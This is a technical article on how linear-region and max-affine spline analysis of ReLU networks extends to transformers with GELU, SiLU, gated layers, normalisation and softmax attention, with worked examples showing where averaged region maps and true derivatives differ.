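# Extending spline and polytope analysis to transformers and smooth activations

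## What are linear regions, and where does a transformer depart from them?

A linear region of a neural network is a part of its input space on which the network computes a single affine function, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) divides its input space into finitely many such regions with flat boundaries, so the function it computes is called piecewise affine. Theorists have counted these regions since 2013 to measure how complicated a function a network can express. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, later took them up as a possible unit of explanation. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, also alternate matrices with nonlinear operations, but several of those operations are not affine on any part of the input space, however small.

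The neurons in a ReLU layer all receive the same input vector $x$. Neuron $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$. It computes its pre-activation, $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, and outputs $\max(0, z_k)$. The points where $z_k = 0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line if the input has two dimensions and a plane if it has three. The neuron outputs $z_k$ on the positive side of this hyperplane and zero on the other. Two inputs lie in the same region if they have the same sign pattern, a list with a 1 for every neuron whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. Each region is therefore defined by linear inequalities, which makes it a convex polyhedron, called a polytope if it is bounded.

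Inside a region the ones and zeros stay put, so they can go on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. If $W$ and $b$ collect the layer's weights and biases, and a second matrix $M$ and vector $c$ turn the neurons' outputs into the network's output $y$, then

$$y = M D (Wx + b) + c = (MDW)\,x + (MDb + c).$$

The region's matrix is $MDW$ and its offset is $MDb + c$. Together they determine the network's output for every input in the region.

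### Three neurons in the plane

Take an input $(x_1, x_2)$ and three neurons with pre-activations

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2, \qquad z_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 1.$$

The three neurons' switching lines are the two axes and the diagonal through $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Only seven of the eight combinations of signs occur.

| Sign pattern | Inequalities | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0,\ x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | triangle |
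| 111 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0,\ x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | unbounded |
| 100 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 \le 0,\ x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | unbounded |
| 101 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 \le 0,\ x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | unbounded |
| 010 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 > 0,\ x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | unbounded |
| 011 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 > 0,\ x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | unbounded |
| 000 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 \le 0$ | unbounded |

The missing pattern is 001, because two numbers that are both zero or negative cannot add up to more than one.

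Now let the network have two outputs, $y_1 = h_1 - 2h_3$ and $y_2 = h_2 - h_3$, where $h_k$ is the output of neuron $k$. In the triangle the third neuron is off, so $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$: the matrix is the identity and the offset is zero. Across the diagonal, in region 111, all three neurons are on and the same formula gives

$$y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} x + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

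At $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lies on the wall between them, both maps give $(0.5, 0.5)$. They have to agree there, since a ReLU has no jump. The two matrices differ by

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the third neuron's output weights times its input weights. That holds for any wall in a network with one hidden layer: crossing it switches one neuron and changes the matrix by one such product.

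Seven is also the most regions that three lines can make. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013) show this in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* by adding one line at a time. A new line in general position crosses each of the $m$ existing lines once. These crossings divide it into $m+1$ stretches, and each stretch splits an old region in two, so the count runs 1, 2, 4, 7. For a layer of $n_1$ neurons with $n_0$ inputs, the maximum is $\sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_1}{j}$, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has feed-forward layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. For a ReLU layer of that size, the formula allows more than $10^{700}$ regions.

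Later layers add more cuts, and these bend. Suppose a neuron in the second layer has pre-activation $y_1 - \tfrac14$. Inside the triangle, its switching boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = \tfrac14$. On the far side of the diagonal, $y_1$ follows a different formula, so the boundary bends at $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ and continues along the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = \tfrac74$. Each piece of the boundary is still flat, and every region is still convex. The matrix of a region is still a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between each consecutive pair, $W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1$ for $L$ hidden layers.

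The term "linear region" has no single agreed meaning. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in common use. In one of their examples, a network of six neurons in two layers has seven sign patterns. Only five of these cover an area of the plane (the others hold on a thinner set, such as a line), and the network computes only three different affine functions, because separate patterns can lead to the same map. Defining regions by sign pattern and counting only full-dimensional pieces preserves information about the individual neurons, and gives five regions here. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. In practice,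 one computes the region of a given input, which takes a single run of the network, instead of listing every region.

### A layer as a maximum of affine functions

There is a second way to write the same object, and most attempts to extend the theory start from it. A max-affine spline operator (MASO) is a layer each of whose outputs is the largest of $R$ affine functions of the input:

$$[S(x)]_k = \max_{r = 1, \dots, R} \big( \langle A_{k,r},\, x \rangle + B_{k,r} \big).$$

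Here $A_{k,r}$ is the slope vector of the $r$-th piece of output $k$, and $B_{k,r}$ is its offset. A ReLU neuron has two pieces ($R = 2$). The first has zero slope and offset, the second has slope $w_k$ and offset $b_k$, and the neuron outputs the larger of the two, $\max(0, w_k \cdot x + b_k)$. The absolute value, $\max(z, -z)$, also has two pieces. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, has one piece for each number, and a purely affine layer has only one piece.

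The slopes and offsets in the formula determine the region boundaries, because the piece that applies at $x$ is whichever is largest there. The regions therefore need no separate description. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes the computation as two steps: find the region that contains the input, then apply that region's affine map. It records the first step as a row of zeros with a single 1 for the selected piece. To extend the analysis to smooth activations, it replaces that row with probabilities, called a soft region assignment.

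In *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), and at greater length in *Mad Max* (2018), the same two researchers proved the main theorem, that a linear operation followed by a convex, piecewise-affine one is a MASO. A large class of deep networks are therefore compositions of MASOs. A layer with a skip connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output, is still a MASO because $x_k + \max(0, z_k)$ equals $\max(x_k,\, x_k + z_k)$. Only the individual layers must be convex. In the example above, $y_1$ subtracts twice a ReLU and is not convex, yet the network is two MASOs in sequence. The piecewise-affine condition excludes any activation that curves.

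### Why interpretability researchers took an interest

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's computation, which requires a basic unit of description. Single neurons work poorly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to dog noses and metal poles. The usual alternative is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons that stands for one concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) argues that scaling a vector can change its meaning even though its direction stays the same. In the three-neuron network, the input $(0.2, 0.3)$ lies in the triangle and maps to itself. Multiplying it by four keeps its direction but moves it beyond the diagonal to $(0.8, 1.2)$, which the network maps to $(-1.2,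 0.2)$.

Inside a linear region, one matrix and one offset completely describe the network's behaviour, so a direction has the same effect at every point. Black and colleagues argued that neighbouring regions should behave similarly, since their sign patterns (which they call "spline codes") differ in one neuron. They proposed groups of nearby regions as the natural units of meaning.

Their evidence was mixed. When they clustered tokens (the words and word-pieces a language model reads) by sign pattern in GPT-2 small, they got recognisable groups, such as decimal points or phrases about spans of time. But directions they extracted from the same model with a standard factorisation method were also largely monosemantic, and the case for regions over directions would have been strong only if they had not been. They were also unsure whether the gain in accuracy justified dealing with so many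 regions. In addition, GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth activation, so a sign pattern computed by thresholding at zero does not identify an exact region. They left smooth activations as an open problem, along with how to talk about polytopes at all once attention multiplies vectors at different positions together.

### One transformer block

A transformer holds one vector $x_i$ of length $d$ for each token $i$ of its input, and a stack of blocks updates these vectors in turn. In the arrangement now common in language models, a block normalises the vectors, lets each token take in information from itself and earlier tokens (attention), and then passes each token separately through a feed-forward layer. With $u_i = \mathrm{Norm}(x_i)$, the attention step computes

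$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, V_h u_j, \qquad \alpha^{h}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s^{h}_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s^{h}_{im})}, \qquad s^{h}_{ij} = \frac{(Q_h u_i) \cdot (K_h u_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Each of the $H$ heads has its own learned matrices $Q_h$, $K_h$, $V_h$ and $O_h$, and $d_h$ is the length of the vectors it compares. The score $s^h_{ij}$ measures how well token $i$ matches token $j$. The softmax, the fraction in the middle, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the vectors $V_h u_j$. Two residual connections, the transformer's skip connections, complete the block:

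$$x'_i = x_i + a_i, \qquad x''_i = x'_i + F\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x'_i)\big).$$

The normalisation is one of

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The feed-forward layer $F$ is either the plain or the gated version of

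$$F(u) = W_2\, \varphi(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2, \qquad F(u) = W_2 \big( \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g u) \odot W_p u \big),$$

with an activation function $\varphi$ such as GELU in the first. The second is the SwiGLU layer.

Geometric studies often simplify these equations, and their theorems then hold for the simplified version. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) omits normalisation from its equations for the block. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) includes normalisation only before the feed-forward layer, and the second residual connection in its equations adds $x_i$ instead of $x'_i$.

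The learned matrices and the residual additions in the block are affine, so they keep a piecewise affine function piecewise affine. If $\varphi$ were ReLU and the block had neither normalisation nor attention, the stack would be a ReLU network with skip connections, exactly affine on each of its regions.

### Four departures

Strictly speaking, linear regions do not describe an actual transformer block. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) explains why exact GELU, SiLU, softmax and both normalisations (with $\epsilon > 0$) are real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series gives their values around every input. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, and an analytic function that is affine on any open patch is affine everywhere. A transformer made of these parts, with the number of tokens held fixed, therefore has no linear regions unless the entire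 network is one affine map. However, the parts depart from linearity in different ways, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Of the transformer components that depart from linear regions, smooth activations are the most like ReLU. GELU and SiLU both multiply the pre-activation $z$ by a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases; for SiLU the gate is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 5$ SiLU gives 4.97, close to ReLU's 5, while at $z = -1$ it gives $-0.27$ where ReLU gives 0. With a smooth activation, there is no sharp boundary between regions and the map within them is no longer exactly affine, although an affine map is still a good approximation far from $z = 0$.

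A gated layer multiplies two projections of the same input $u$. Replacing SiLU with ReLU isolates the effect of this product. One hidden unit then computes $\max(0,\, g \cdot u)\,(p \cdot u)$, where $g$ and $p$ are weight vectors. This function is zero on one side of a hyperplane and quadratic on the other, so the product stops the unit from being affine within each region but leaves the boundary between regions sharp. In SwiGLU, SiLU blurs that boundary.

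Normalisation is not affine because it divides by a norm that depends on the input. Its other steps are simpler, since subtracting the mean is linear and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ act affinely. If we ignore the tiny $\epsilon$, doubling the input of RMSNorm leaves the output unchanged, which is true of an affine map only if it is constant. Any ReLU neurons after the normalisation still have sharp switching boundaries, though these may curve.

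Attention is linear in the vectors $u_j$ as long as the weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ are fixed. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1, and Ma and Wolfinger begin with this single-token case for that reason. With two tokens, the weights depend on the input. Let the vectors be single numbers, set every matrix to 1, leave out the normalisation, and take first token 0 and second token $t$. The second token's scores are 0 and $t^2$, and its output is $t/(1 + e^{-t^2})$. This is 0.73 at $t = 1$ and 1.96 at $t = 2$, so doubling the token multiplies the output by about 2.7. The output also has no sharp switch, since softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Input-dependent attention weights therefore remove both the affine map and the sharp boundary. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) says that theorists turned to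 hard attention because the exponentials make softmax awkward to analyse. Hard attention gives all the weight to the best-scoring token, so there are again boundaries to count.

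## What replaces a region when the activation is smooth?

A SiLU or GELU neuron never uses just one of its two affine pieces, zero and its pre-activation $z$. Balestriero and Baraniuk's soft region assignment gives each piece a weight instead of choosing one. They derived it from a statistical model in which ReLU and SiLU use the same probabilities in two different ways. Averaging the pieces with these weights gives the neuron's output exactly, but it doesn't show how that output responds to a small change in the input, which is often more useful to know for interpretability.

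### Choosing a region as vector quantisation

Vector quantisation compresses data by keeping a short list of reference vectors, called centroids, and storing for each input only the index of the nearest one. The choice of piece in a max-affine neuron has almost the same form. The squared distance from an input $x$ to the slope vector $A_r$ of piece $r$ is

$$\|x - A_r\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\langle A_r, x\rangle + \|A_r\|^2.$$

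Since $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every piece, the nearest slope vector is the one that maximizes $\langle A_r, x\rangle - \tfrac12\|A_r\|^2$. This is the max-affine rule with the offset fixed at $B_r = -\tfrac12\|A_r\|^2$. K-means clustering assigns points to clusters by the same rule, with the slope vectors as centroids. For a ReLU neuron, the centroids are the origin and the weight vector $w$, and this offset puts the switching hyperplane halfway between them.

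Trained neurons have other biases, which push the hyperplane towards one centroid or the other. K-means has no parameter for this, so Balestriero and Baraniuk replaced it with a Gaussian mixture, a model in which each data point comes from one of several bell-shaped clusters. To generate an input, draw a piece $r$ with probability $\pi_r$, take its slope vector $A_r$, and add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every coordinate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a given input came from piece $r$:

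$$p(r \mid x) \propto \pi_r \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|x - A_r\|^2\big).$$

Now set $\pi_r \propto \exp(B_r + \tfrac12\|A_r\|^2)$. The squared lengths cancel, and what remains is

$$p(r \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\langle A_r, x\rangle + B_r)}{\sum_{q}\exp(\langle A_q, x\rangle + B_q)}.$$

The bias now represents how common each cluster is. The most probable piece is the one with the largest affine function, so choosing only that piece ("hard inference") in this mixture gives the ordinary max-affine layer. With the two pieces of a ReLU neuron, it gives ReLU.

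The mixture gives a principled way to attach probabilities to the pieces, but it doesn't describe real activations. Each neuron in the layer gets its own two-cluster model of the same input vector, and nobody fits these models to data. The priors are also odd. A neuron with zero bias and a weight vector of length 1 has prior probability $e^{1/2}/(1+e^{1/2}) \approx 0.62$ of being on. (Balestriero and Baraniuk report the same 0.62 for a freshly initialised network but read it as favouring the inactive state, which contradicts their own formula.)

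### SiLU from ReLU's two pieces

Hard inference selects the most probable piece and discards the probabilities. Pre-activations of 0.1 and 5 therefore both count as "on", although the first is much closer to the boundary. Soft inference keeps the probabilities and uses them as weights to average the pieces.

A ReLU neuron's two pieces have the values 0 and $z = w\cdot x + b$, so the formula above gives

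$$p(\text{off}) = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^z} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad p(\text{on}) = \frac{e^z}{e^0 + e^z} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} = \sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The averaged output is

$$p(\text{off})\cdot 0 + p(\text{on})\cdot z = z\,\sigma(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(z).$$

SiLU's gate is exactly the mixture's probability that the neuron is on. This probability is 0.525 at $z = 0.1$ and 0.993 at $z = 5$. Since $z$ equals the distance from the switching hyperplane times $\|w\|$, the gate lies between 5% and 95% for inputs within about $2.94/\|w\|$ of the hyperplane. The blurred boundary is therefore narrower for neurons with larger weights.

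The same steps work for any max-affine layer. The absolute value has the pieces $z$ and $-z$, and its soft version is $z\tanh z$. Max-pooling becomes softmax pooling, which averages the inputs with weights proportional to their exponentials. The soft versions need not be convex. SiLU, for example, has a minimum of about $-0.28$ near $z = -1.28$ and rises back towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative, so it is not a maximum of any number of affine functions.

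### The entropy term and swish

The soft weights also solve an optimisation problem, which makes it easier to see what would have to change to get other activations. Let $t$, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the "on" piece. The averaged output is $tz$. Maximising $tz$ alone gives $t = 1$ when $z$ is positive and $t = 0$ when it is negative, which is ReLU again. Now add the Shannon entropy of the choice,

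$$H(t) = -t\ln t - (1-t)\ln(1-t),$$

which is zero when $t$ is 0 or 1 and largest at $t = \tfrac12$. Setting the derivative of $tz + H(t)$ to zero gives

$$z - \ln\frac{t}{1-t} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sigma(z).$$

Balestriero and Baraniuk call this an entropy-penalised maximisation, though what it penalises is certainty. They then put a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 on the two terms and maximise $\beta\, tz + (1-\beta)H(t)$. The solution is

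$$t = \sigma\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,z\Big),$$

and the output $tz$ is swish, $z\,\sigma(\eta z)$, with slope parameter $\eta = \beta/(1-\beta)$. Other researchers had found swish by experiment a year earlier, without a theory behind it.

| $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Gate at $z=1$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $z/2$, linear |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | SiLU |
| 0.63 | 1.702 | 0.846 | close to GELU |
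| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9999 | close to ReLU |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | ReLU |

In the mixture, $\eta$ is the inverse of the noise variance, provided the priors change with the noise to keep the boundary fixed. Assignments become more confident as the noise decreases, and the activation becomes ReLU in the limit of zero noise.

At the best $t$, the whole objective $tz + H(t)$ equals $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth activation called softplus. SiLU keeps the term $tz$ and drops the entropy. Softplus smooths the maximum itself and lies above ReLU everywhere, while SiLU smooths the choice of piece and lies below ReLU everywhere except at zero, where they are equal. At $z = 1$, SiLU is 0.731, ReLU is 1 and softplus is 1.313.

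Hu and Balestriero (2025) applied this in *Curvature Tuning*. They replaced the ReLUs in pretrained image classifiers with an equal mix of swish and a rescaled softplus, so that the two shifts would partly cancel, and adjusted $\beta$ without training the network further. When they transferred ImageNet classifiers to 13 other tasks, the mix improved performance by 3.46% in relative terms, against 2.96% for softplus alone and 0.23% for swish alone. These gains are probably overstated, because they chose $\beta$ by its score on the test set. The paper also incorrectly states that the activation becomes linear at $\beta = 0$, where its formula gives the nonlinear function $\tfrac14 z + \tfrac12\ln(1+e^z)$. This did not affect the results, since they only searched $\beta$ from 0.5 upwards.

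Hu and Balestriero also tried two small vision transformers, replacing GELU with ReLU in the feed-forward layers because the theory starts from a max-affine layer. Across nine datasets, the relative gains averaged 2.43% and 3.33%. They note that the guarantee covers those layers only one at a time, because attention does not fit the framework.

### GELU needs a different penalty

GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most $z$. It resembles SiLU, but no choice of $\beta$ produces it, because Shannon entropy always leads to a gate $t$ whose log-odds, $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, are proportional to $z$. The log-odds of GELU's gate, $\Phi(z)$, more than double between $z = 1$ and $z = 2$, from 1.67 to 3.76.

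Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a variant of dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero. In their variant, the probability of keeping a neuron depends on its pre-activation $z$, which is multiplied by 1 with probability $\Phi(z)$ and by 0 otherwise. The average output of this random switch is $z\,\Phi(z)$, which is GELU. Equivalently, standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ can be added to the pre-activation only when deciding whether the neuron is on. If $z + \varepsilon > 0$, the neuron outputs the clean value $z$, and otherwise it outputs 0. If it passed on the noisy value $z + \varepsilon$ instead, the average would be $z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Unlike GELU, that function is convex and always positive.

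Hendrycks and Gimpel also report that networks for handwritten digits and for speech trained competitively with the random switch as their only nonlinearity. Each pass through such a network applies one hard-gated affine map, chosen at random, so the average over regions is an average over the maps the network applies on different passes. A deterministic GELU network doesn't choose a map at random, and the average is only a way of rewriting its output.

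Can the optimisation produce GELU as well? Balestriero and Baraniuk remark, among their suggestions for future work, that other penalties in place of the entropy would create new activations. The one for GELU follows by working backwards. We need a function $P$ for which the maximiser of $tz + P(t)$ is $t = \Phi(z)$. The maximum requires $z + P'(t) = 0$, so $P'(t)$ must equal $-\Phi^{-1}(t)$, and a function with that derivative is

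$$P(t) = \varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(t)\big).$$

Like the entropy, it is concave, vanishes at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and peaks at $t = \tfrac12$, where it equals about 0.399. The maximum value of the objective is $z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)$, the same convex function that comes from letting the noisy value through. GELU is $z$ times the derivative of this function, just as SiLU is $z$ times the derivative of softplus.

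The noise account covers SiLU too, with noise from the logistic distribution in place of the Gaussian. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81, which explains why SiLU switches more gradually than GELU. Compressing the sigmoid corrects most of the difference, and Hendrycks and Gimpel give the approximation

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) \approx z\,\sigma(1.702\,z).$$

The sigmoid approximation to GELU, $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$, is swish with $\eta = 1.702$, so $\beta = 1.702/2.702 \approx 0.63$. At $z = 2$ its gate is 0.968, where the exact one is 0.977. "Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" uses a more accurate hyperbolic tangent formula in its experiments. That formula also has a sigmoid gate, but its log-odds contain a cubic term (roughly $1.596z + 0.071z^3$), so neither it nor the exact GELU is a swish. The construction of a gate that averages two affine pieces therefore carries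 over exactly to GELU networks, but results about $\beta$-weighted assignments carry over only approximately.

### A layer as an average over sign patterns

A whole layer has one gate per neuron. Put the gates $g_1, \dots, g_n$ on the diagonal of a matrix $G$, in the place where the ReLU layer had the matrix $D$ of ones and zeros. The output is

$$y = M G (Wx + b) + c.$$

Now treat each gate as the probability that an independent switch is on. A sign pattern $s$, with a 1 or 0 for each neuron, then has the probability

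$$p_s = \prod_{k=1}^{n} g_k^{\,s_k}(1-g_k)^{1-s_k}.$$

These probabilities sum to one over all $2^n$ patterns, and the patterns in which neuron $k$ is on have total probability $g_k$. If $D_s$ is the diagonal matrix of pattern $s$, it follows that $G = \sum_s p_s D_s$, and hence

$$y = \sum_{s} p_s \big[ M D_s (Wx + b) + c \big].$$

The smooth layer's output is a weighted average of the outputs of all $2^n$ hard-gated affine maps. Computing this average doesn't require listing the maps, because $G$ already contains the sum.

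With SiLU activations, the three-neuron network of the previous section maps the input $(0.2, 0.3)$ to $(0.488, 0.361)$, where the ReLU network gives $(0.2, 0.3)$. The input lies in the triangle, region 110. Its pre-activations are 0.2, 0.3 and $-0.5$, and the gates are 0.550, 0.574 and 0.378. Pattern 110 therefore has a weight of only 0.197, and pattern 001 has a weight of 0.072, even though no input to the ReLU network has that pattern. The weights are spread out because the input is close to all three boundaries on SiLU's scale. With swish at $\eta = 10$, pattern 110 has a weight of 0.83.

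In a layer of realistic size, the true pattern has almost zero probability even when every gate is close to 0 or 1. If each of the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small had a gate of either 0.99 or 0.01, the most probable pattern would have a probability of only $0.99^{3072}$, about $4\times10^{-14}$. It therefore makes sense to ask which region the input "mostly" belongs to for a single neuron, but hardly for the whole layer.

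The theory also assumes that the switches are independent. Balestriero and Baraniuk studied a joint model in which the input is the sum of one slope vector per neuron, plus noise. For ReLU pieces, the probability of a pattern then contains a factor $\exp(-w_k \cdot w_l)$ for every pair of neurons that are both on, so the switches are independent only if their weight vectors are orthogonal. GPT-2 small cannot meet that condition, because at most 768 weight vectors can be mutually orthogonal in 768 dimensions. To support the theory, they showed that a penalty favouring orthogonal weights raised a small image classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.6% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100. This is weak support, because earlier work had already found orthogonal weights useful in other kinds of network without reference to regions.

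The average does not require the neurons to be independent, because any distribution over patterns in which neuron $k$ is on with probability $g_k$ gives the same output. In the example, we can remove the weight of 0.072 from the impossible pattern 001, remove the same amount from 110, and add 0.072 to each of 101 and 010 without changing any gate or the output. The layer's function therefore determines the $n$ gates but not the probabilities of the regions, so it is safer to use "soft sign pattern" to mean the list of gates.

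### The averaged map is not the derivative

In a ReLU region, the matrix $MDW$ does two jobs. Together with its offset it gives the output, and it also gives the rate at which the output changes when the input moves. With smooth gates these jobs need different matrices, because the gates move along with the input. For a single neuron with output $z\,g(z)$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[z\,g(z)\big] = g(z) + z\,g'(z).$$

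The averaged map has slope $g(z)$ and misses the second term. For SiLU, $g'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, and three pre-activations show the difference:

| Pre-activation | Output | Gate (slope of averaged map) | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-0.269$ | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 |

On a graph of SiLU, the gate is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve, and the true slope is the slope of the tangent at that point. On ReLU's graph, the two lines coincide everywhere except at the kink. For SiLU at $z = -1$, the gate is nearly four times the true slope. At $z = 2$, the true slope is 1.091, while ReLU's two linear pieces have slopes 0 and 1. A weighted average of 0 and 1 lies between 0 and 1, so no soft assignment to those pieces can give the correct slope there. The same is true for every $z$ above about 1.28,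 where SiLU's slope exceeds 1, and every $z$ below about $-1.28$, where it is negative.

Making the activation sharper leaves fewer inputs where the gate and the slope differ substantially, but it does not reduce their maximum difference. Swish with parameter $\eta$ is SiLU with both axes shrunk by the factor $\eta$, so its slopes take the same values, only nearer to the boundary. For every finite $\eta$, the gate and the slope differ by up to 0.224, at $|z| \approx 1.54/\eta$.

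GELU behaves the same way. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) gives GELU's derivative as $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$. At $z = -1$, the gate $\Phi(z)$ is 0.159 and the derivative is $-0.083$, so a slight increase in the pre-activation lowers the output even though the gate is positive.

For the convex relatives, the gate is exactly the slope: the derivative of softplus is $\sigma(z)$, and the derivative of $z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)$ is $\Phi(z)$. But the gate-weighted average of the pieces no longer equals the output. One ReLU matrix gives both the output and the slope, while a sigmoid or Gaussian gate gives one or the other, depending on the smoothing, and transformers use the kind that gives the output.

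For a layer, the Jacobian (the matrix of true partial derivatives) is

$$J = M(G + E)W,$$

where $E$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $z_k\,g'(z_k)$. Take the three-neuron example once more, with SiLU at $(0.2, 0.3)$:

$$MGW = \begin{pmatrix} -0.205 & -0.755 \\ -0.378 & 0.197 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.079 & -0.520 \\ -0.260 & 0.388 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entries have opposite signs. Increasing $x_1$ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the first output from 0.4875 to 0.4934, but the averaged map predicts a decrease. So the averaged map can get the sign of an effect wrong, even in a three-neuron network at an ordinary input. Researchers face the same choice between holding the gates fixed and differentiating through them when they compute frozen maps of whole models.

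### A probabilistic spline code, and an objection

Black and colleagues left smooth activations as an open problem, but they briefly sketched an answer in Appendix C. They write that a smooth activation calls for a "probabilistic" spline code instead of a binary one. Under this code, the affine transformation at an input is an interpolation of all the regions' transformations, weighted by the input's probability of belonging to each region. They cite the 2018 extension as covering functions such as GELU and Swish, though the extension is exact for Swish and approximate for GELU. They did not run experiments with the probabilistic code.

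The interpolation reproduces the output, as shown above. But their argument for regions concerned the effect of a step along a direction, which depends on the Jacobian, and the interpolated map is not the Jacobian. Appendix C does not mention the difference, and a reader could easily mistake the interpolated matrix for the layer's local linear behaviour.

When the work appeared on an online forum, one reader raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that regions are hard to extend to activations that are not piecewise linear, whereas if layers are treated simply as functions, a smooth activation just makes the functions smoother. To judge whether scaling an activation vector had moved it too far, the reader suggested checking how much the derivative had changed between the two points instead of counting the boundaries crossed. Sharkey, joint first author of the paper with Black, answered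 that the 2018 framework already handles such activations by replacing the binary entries in the spline code with values between 0 and 1, but he did not address the suggestion about the derivative.

Measuring changes in the derivative works well for its intended purpose. In a ReLU network, the derivative changes only at region boundaries, so this measure detects the same crossings as a count but weights each one by how much it alters the map. It also applies to smooth activations without modification, though the values differ a little. As $z$ goes from $-\infty$ to $\infty$, a SiLU neuron's slope falls from 0 to $-0.10$, rises to 1.10 and settles at 1, for a total change of 1.40, compared with 1 for ReLU.

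The derivative of the whole network does not determine which neurons are involved. If two neurons switch together and their contributions cancel, the derivative stays the same while the sign pattern changes in two places. Black and colleagues clustered tokens by which neurons were on, and a list of gates is the natural smooth counterpart for that purpose. The derivative is better for finding how far a direction can be scaled before its effect changes.

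## How far are GELU, SiLU and gated layers from piecewise-linear ones?

GELU and SiLU networks have no exact linear regions because an analytic function that is affine on one open patch is affine everywhere. To prove this, suppose an analytic network $f$ equals an affine function $\ell$ on an open patch. Take a point $x_0$ in the patch and any other input $y$, and follow the difference along the straight line between them:

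$$h(t) = (f-\ell)\big(x_0 + t\,(y-x_0)\big).$$

The function $h$ is analytic and is zero for small $t$. Suppose it stops being zero somewhere before $t=1$, and let $T$ be the largest value such that $h=0$ on $[0,T]$. Every derivative of $h$ is zero just to the left of $T$ and, by continuity, at $T$. The power series around $T$ then has only zero coefficients, so $h$ stays zero a little beyond $T$, which contradicts the choice of $T$. Hence $h(1)=0$, so $f(y)=\ell(y)$ for every $y$.

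This argument does not apply to ReLU because ReLU has no power series around $z=0$. Stargalla and colleagues call an input a breakpoint if the function is not affine on any open set containing it. The breakpoints of a ReLU network form thin boundaries between its regions, while every input to an analytic network is a breakpoint unless the network is affine.

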